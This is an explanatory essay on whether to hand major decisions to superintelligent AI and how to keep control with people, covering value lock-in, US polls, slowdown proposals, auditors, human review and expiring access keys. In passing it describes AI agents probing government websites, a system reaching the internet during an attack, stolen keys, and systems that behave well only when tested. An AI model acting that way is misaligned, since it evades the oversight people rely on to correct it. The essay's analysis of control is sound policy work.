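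Together, Wang's claims seem to imply that nobody should build a system that far beyond human ability, but he doesn't say so. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, complained that Wang offers no alternative and doesn't say that Meta will slow down, according to Common Dreams. Zvi makes the same complaint about most company leaders, who he thinks reject handovers without having a better idea. The only plan he knows that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence.

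### The case for handing over

Alexander compares the state to a service provider that supplies order, coordination and redistribution, and people happily automate other services. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would use them, so he sees no reason to make an exception for legislators. He asks readers to imagine an election in 2028 with four well-known human politicians and a future version of Claude on the ballot. This Claude can't lie, wants nothing for itself, knows when to consult wiser people, and is closer to the voter's opinions than any of the politicians are. He thinks someone who votes on competence and character should vote for it.

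He also fears what will happen otherwise. He thinks many current politicians are very bad, and that fifty more years of decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. Robot armies would also make a coup easier. His mildest proposal is therefore to build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy rather than to any person. He calls this "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular republic. One objection is that this army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, because a guardian of the constitution has to decide for itself when the constitution is in danger.

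Humans have a poor record of governing themselves, but the worst failures came under governments that nobody could correct. Tens of millions of Chinese people starved around 1960 while local officials reported record harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A superintelligence wouldn't need newspapers to find out that people were hungry, but it might still need someone to tell it that its idea of a good life was wrong, and it might be able to ignore them.

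The comparison with experts has a similar limit. People let surgeons and pilots decide for them because they can withdraw that permission. Claude is an attractive candidate in Alexander's election partly because voters could remove it in 2032. His last proposal, "God", goes further. According to Teslo, he says he would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and for humanity, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Good reasons to elect an AI president for four years aren't enough to support letting an AI make that choice.

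### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Even a reliably kind superintelligence could be mistaken about what is good for people, and so could the people who instructed it. If one had taken charge in 1800 and served the values of most governments, it would have protected slavery and kept women from voting. People changed their minds about these things by arguing, rebelling and living with the results. Philosophers call closing off such changes "value lock-in".

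A wiser system would serve the values people were moving towards. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligence pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had developed further together. This lets values change, but the AI works out how. People couldn't check its answer without knowing what they would think after learning things they haven't learned. Some people suspect that keeping control is itself part of what humanity wants. If so, a superintelligence that read people's wishes correctly would decline to steer the world, or would do so only on terms that let people dismiss it.

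An invented example shows how much permanence matters. Suppose self-government is worth 60 per generation and government by a superintelligence is worth 100. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the system adopts a mistaken idea of what is good for people, which cuts the value to 20 for as long as the mistake lasts. If people can correct the mistake before the next generation, the handover is worth an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 per generation. If they can never correct it, the average starts at 92, falls to about 63 in the sixth generation, drops below the value of self-government in the seventh, at about 58, and continues towards 20.

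Alexander could reply that self-government isn't safe either. If people had a 10% chance in each generation of destroying everything for good, the value of self-government would fall to about 29 by the seventh generation, and even the permanent handover would be better throughout. So the case for a permanent handover depends on people being very likely to ruin themselves and having no other way to prevent it. A handover that people could correct would still be much better than either, if they managed to keep the ability to correct it.

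### Agreeing on behalf of the unborn

In the example, the people who agreed to the permanent handover would have a 90% chance of escaping any mistake in their own generation. By the seventh generation, their descendants would more likely than not be living with one. Political thinkers have argued for centuries about whether one generation may bind later ones. In 1689 the English Parliament submitted "themselves, their heirs and posterities" to King William and Queen Mary for ever. Edmund Burke appealed to this promise in 1790, and Thomas Paine replied that no parliament had the right to bind people who didn't yet exist. Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should lapse after 19 years, his estimate of a generation's length. James Madison objected that the living also inherit benefits, such as roads and other public works, and may owe something in return.

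Madison is right that people can't avoid shaping the lives of those who come later. But an inherited law binds people much less if they can repeal it, and Parliament has changed the rules of succession since 1689. An irreversible handover would be the kind of promise Paine attacked, with a ruler able to enforce it.

A handover might wrong the descendants even if their lives were good. It would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it. That makes it hard to say that it harmed those whose lives were good. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka tested this kind of reasoning with the case of a couple who have a child only because a rich man has paid them to produce a slave for him. The child's life is worth living, and she wouldn't exist without the contract, but most people think her parents wrong her. If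 they are right, people can wrong someone by the position they bring her into, even if her only alternative was never to exist.

Later generations might well approve of the arrangement, but their approval would be weak evidence that they would have agreed to it beforehand, because they would have formed their opinions in a world run by the superintelligence. People today can't avoid choosing for their descendants by doing nothing, because some of those descendants might die of diseases that a superintelligence would have cured. But if people refuse a handover, their children can still agree to one later, whereas a permanent handover can't be reversed.

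### What the public says

Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come into a handover. The available polls cover only Americans. The most direct is by Blue Rose Research, which, according to Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026), asked a representative sample of adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Related questions appear in polls covered by AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The table paraphrases the questions.

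| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose, in Teslo | Slightly more than 2,000 US adults | Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| Blue Rose, in Teslo | The same | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| AP-NORC, in AP | US adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% say extremely or very important |
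| Fox News | 1,004 registered voters, February–March 2026 | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned, 47% not very or not at all |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | Americans, October 2026 | Risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% say high |
| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | 2,051 US adults, September 2026 | What to do about AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |

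The wording of the questions probably matters a good deal. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, while very few of CBS's respondents wanted to stop AI altogether. These answers may be compatible, because someone could want to keep today's tools but not want more powerful ones built. The Ipsos question is about becoming dependent on AI, which could happen without any handover.

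Teslo interprets the Blue Rose results as a rejection of AI that has gone right. The results are good evidence that most Americans don't want AI to run the world, but weaker evidence of why. Someone who says no may value self-government, or may not believe that the AI would be kind. It would be better to ask people to choose between two futures with equally good health, wealth and safety, one governed by people and the other by AI.

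How much the polls should count depends on what people stand to lose. If only welfare matters, the polls are just people's forecasts of what would make them happy, which are often wrong. If self-government matters in itself, most people's refusal is a strong reason not to impose a handover on them, even if they would have enjoyed it.

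## What could keep the main decisions in human hands?

Most Americans don't want AI to run the world, but their preference will have little effect unless they can enforce it. Proposals for keeping humans in control differ in which of the four abilities they protect and in whether they would still work if nobody could tell what the AI systems' goals were.

### Slowing AI down

The most prominent proposals would slow AI development so that safety research can keep up. Companies now write their own safety commitments, and Pachocki wants governments to turn these into "safety bars" that a company must clear before it develops more capable systems. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He hopes companies will often slow down voluntarily until these bars exist, because he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full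 speed for much longer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

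On 30 November he followed this with principles for a federal law. Under one of them, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

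The example with r = 1.5, in which ten doublings of the software level took 17.5 months, gives a rough idea of how much delay such waits would cause. If each doubling produced a new model, and research stopped until the company was allowed to use it, nine waits of 14 days would stretch the total to about 22 months, and nine waits of 75 days to about 40. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. A company might also divide a large improvement into steps too small to trigger the rule.

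A waiting period gives people a chance to decide whether to take the next step. They can benefit from it without knowing the system's goals, but waiting won't reveal those goals. If a system behaves well whenever it expects to be tested, people may learn little more from 90 days of tests than from 14.

Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. The limit could rise as safety techniques or people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it could do far more than they can understand. The limit would therefore protect people's ability to know what the system is doing.

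It would be hard to measure, though. OpenAI suggests starting from perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and combining it with other tests. Pachocki accepts that the scores are difficult to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity and still become much more capable.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would also make it harder for a small group to take over. The main objection is that a long delay could mean many more deaths like that of Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The planners'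 best reply is that people can shorten a delay if safety research goes well, but may be unable to undo a loss of control.

### Slowing down alone

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (text reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They do not ask for an immediate slowdown.

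The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a problem in game theory in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, although all of them would prefer that everybody slowed down. In that situation, any agreement to slow down needs penalties, because each company has a reason to break it.

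Executives who believe their own warnings may face a different problem. If they expect a race to end in disaster for them too, they would rather slow down as long as their rivals did the same, so they would mainly need proof that their rivals were slowing down. OpenAI says it has had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom. Outsiders can't be sure which problem the companies face, so an agreement would be safer with both inspections and penalties.

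Governments face the same pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). His reason was that the country is far ahead of China. But a country that is a year ahead could spend part of that year on safety and still be in front. However, neither side knows the exact size of the lead, and spies could wipe it out by stealing a model.

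Pachocki thinks defence is the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure systems, so people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new protections.

This argument assumes that defenders can tell whether their own AI is aligned. If they can't, they may be adding another system they need to defend against. The need for defence also justifies using existing models to repair vital systems more than it justifies training the next generation at full speed. Pachocki himself warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

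People also disagree about who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead might well prefer a slower race. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this concern by asking for legislation, though a company that helps write the rules can still shape them to suit itself.

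### Letting outsiders see in

People can't decide when to slow an intelligence explosion if they don't know that one has begun. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider making companies report on how they automate AI research. The reports could cover how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Economists need the spending breakdown to estimate r. Governments could also require companies to explain how they decide to give AI systems a larger role, who oversees those systems, and what has gone wrong.

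A company could leave things out of its reports, so Chan and colleagues also suggest outside auditors. These auditors might test systems before the company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators.

Such evaluators might have helped OpenAI connect the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. They could notice that a system had reached the internet without knowing its goals. But they wouldn't make those goals any easier to determine, and would probably rely on AI to go through most of the records.

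They would also need someone with the power to act on what they found. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings about its safety and soundness but hadn't forced the bank to fix the problems in time. Amodei's proposed law would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, following clear procedures.

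Governments could abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain threat during a contract dispute is a reason to take this warning seriously. A government with inspectors in every laboratory would also know where to find the most capable systems if it wanted to use them in a coup.

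Legislators could reduce the danger by applying the same thresholds to every company, making the regulator publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court. Chan and colleagues would also give citizens' groups timely access to AI that can detect and document unlawful uses of AI, including by the government.

### Systems that people need to trust less

Developers could also build AI systems that would be less dangerous if the systems turned out to have bad goals. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes systems that are superhuman in particular fields, such as medicine or energy, and have limited autonomy. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, gives the example of MAI-DxO, which correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult medical cases, while human doctors diagnosed at most about 20%. The doctors could not consult colleagues or reference books, so the real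 gap is probably smaller.

If people lost confidence in a system that only did medicine, they could replace it without shutting down anything else, so this approach mainly protects their ability to reverse course. It assumes that the limits hold, and MAI-DxO shows why they might not. Microsoft got its best results by having MAI-DxO direct a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The restriction was in how Microsoft used the model, which somebody else could use for almost anything. Suleyman also concedes that developers of less safe systems might move faster, and that preventing this will take coordination between companies and governments.

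Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even when obeying would benefit the person who gave them. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, they start from the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law. Such agents could restore some of the protection a country loses when machines replace soldiers and clerks. They would also help carry out the public's choices, provided those choices had become law.

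Existing laws may not fit AI well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to establish in a machine. A ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law and have AI agents enforce the new version. And if an agent's goals are opaque, supervised tests can't easily show whether it would obey the law unsupervised. Buyers may not insist on law-abiding agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and observes that the prediction hasn't come true.

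Yoshua Bengio would rather avoid building AI agents where possible. In 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events and state how uncertain its answers were, but have no goals and take no actions of its own. People could ask it about a policy's likely effects and then decide for themselves. They could also use its predictions to block any action by an ordinary AI agent that was too likely to cause harm.

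This proposal would mostly help people know what they were choosing. If it worked, it would remove the problem of unknown goals, but developers would still have to show that training had produced a system without goals. Someone could also easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent, for example by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would make the most money and carries out the answer.

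A safeguard that blocks actions based on their estimated chance of harm protects less well the more actions it has to judge. Suppose a company allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. If its agents take ten million actions a day, an average of almost ten a day could cause serious harm, even if every estimate is accurate.

### When human approval becomes a formality

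Many safeguards rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what an AI system does. This gives people control only if that person can recognise a bad decision and is willing to reject it. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good evidence against it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could see the images and could have ignored the suggestion.

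Working conditions can make this worse. From 2014, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule it, but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. This may be partly because the algorithm was often right, but clerks also lacked time and worried about what their supervisors would say.

More reliable AI can weaken human review. Suppose a system makes one bad decision in a thousand, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones but also wrongly objects to 1% of the good ones. In two thousand decisions, she will make on average about twenty mistaken objections and one correct one. About 95% of her objections will therefore be wrong, which gives her employer a reason to discourage them. If she has to review a thousand decisions in an eight-hour day, she also has less than half a minute for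 each.

Airports have a partial remedy. Their X-ray software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. AI companies could similarly plant bad decisions among the ones people review. If reviewers approved most of the planted decisions, that would show that their approvals meant little. But this works only for mistakes that people can imagine, and a superintelligence might make other kinds.

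### Decisions reserved for people

Reviewers could judge decisions better if they had fewer of them and more time for each. A country could reserve certain decisions for people, such as going to war, changing the constitution, putting AI in charge of the power grid, or training a much more capable model. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reserving a few decisions a year would slow a government or company very little, so competition would put less pressure on people to hand them to AI.

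Reserving a decision for humans may give them little control if the same AI drafts all the options. Legislators could require competing proposals from separate AI systems and from a human team, though the AI systems could still narrow the choice if they cooperated with each other.

Governments could also grant AI systems authority that expires unless people renew it. Britain's Parliament has generally authorised the army only for limited periods since 1689, and it now has to pass a new Armed Forces Act about every five years. Expiry puts the burden on those who want to keep the arrangement, because they have to win a vote to renew it.

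Renewal can become automatic too. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Operators could enforce an expiry date on an AI system by giving it access keys that stop working after a set time. This would work whatever the system's goals were, as long as it couldn't forge or steal new keys. The July attack showed that theft is a real risk.

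If hospitals and water supplies would fail without a system, people would also keep renewing its authority, however badly it behaved. They can avoid this by keeping the ability to run vital services themselves. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. A utility that had got rid of its manual controls or trained engineers could not have restored power this way.

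Keeping people able to run essential services without AI protects their ability to reverse course better than most of the other proposals, and it works even if they know nothing about the system's goals. But it costs money every year and seems wasteful until something goes wrong. Skills also fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the practice operators need, even though they still have to take over when something unusual happens. Regular drills would help. As an economy run by AI grew, people might be able to maintain only basic supplies of food, water, power and medicine by hand, but that could still be enough for them to refuse to renew the AI's authority.

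### Choices that can wait

Other choices might be irreversible no matter how many engineers stayed in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring many such choices in quick succession, such as who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings should have. They illustrate the time pressure by imagining the past century compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

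People could postpone irreversible choices until they had more time and perhaps better advice. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did something similar by setting aside rival claims to territory, and it is still in force. But countries had little to gain from Antarctica at the time. An AI-run economy that doubled every year might soon need the resources of space, and the first country to take them would be making an irreversible choice for everyone.

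MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some decisions can't wait. For example, agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives may be possible only before an intelligence explosion. This is plausible because a country is more willing to promise to share if it doesn't yet know that it will win. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries in advance.

### Laws, agreements and pauses in December 2026

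Governments have so far adopted only weak versions of these ideas.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Promises internal controls and outside auditors |
| US–China agreements, September 2026 | The two governments, politically | Set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
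| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models | Requires published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Similar developers, from January 2027 | Imposes similar duties |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Companies that sign it | Sets out ways to comply with the EU's AI Act |

These measures mostly help people know what companies are doing, and they do so incompletely. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. None of the American measures lets a regulator stop a company from training a model.

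Stronger bills may not become law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, some safety experts say Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. A ban would avoid the problem of unknown goals, but it would have to define superintelligence before anyone built it, and other countries would have to join. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, but Trump could still veto a bill.

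AI developers have paused training voluntarily, but only briefly. OpenAI first halted training after the attack on Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it was moving resources into safety. It halted training of its latest models again in late September, after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Condon reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Training restarted on 1 October, less than a week later, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

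Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that the company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both continued to release models. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. These releases don't break the companies' promises, because both say they plan to moderate the pace of development, not stop it.

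But a company can keep a promise like that at almost any speed. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to set an example from the front also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. Anthropic says it will delay training further if its safeguards aren't ready. It will face a harder test in January, when it must make that decision as a newly listed company with shareholders to answer to and rivals that may not be waiting.
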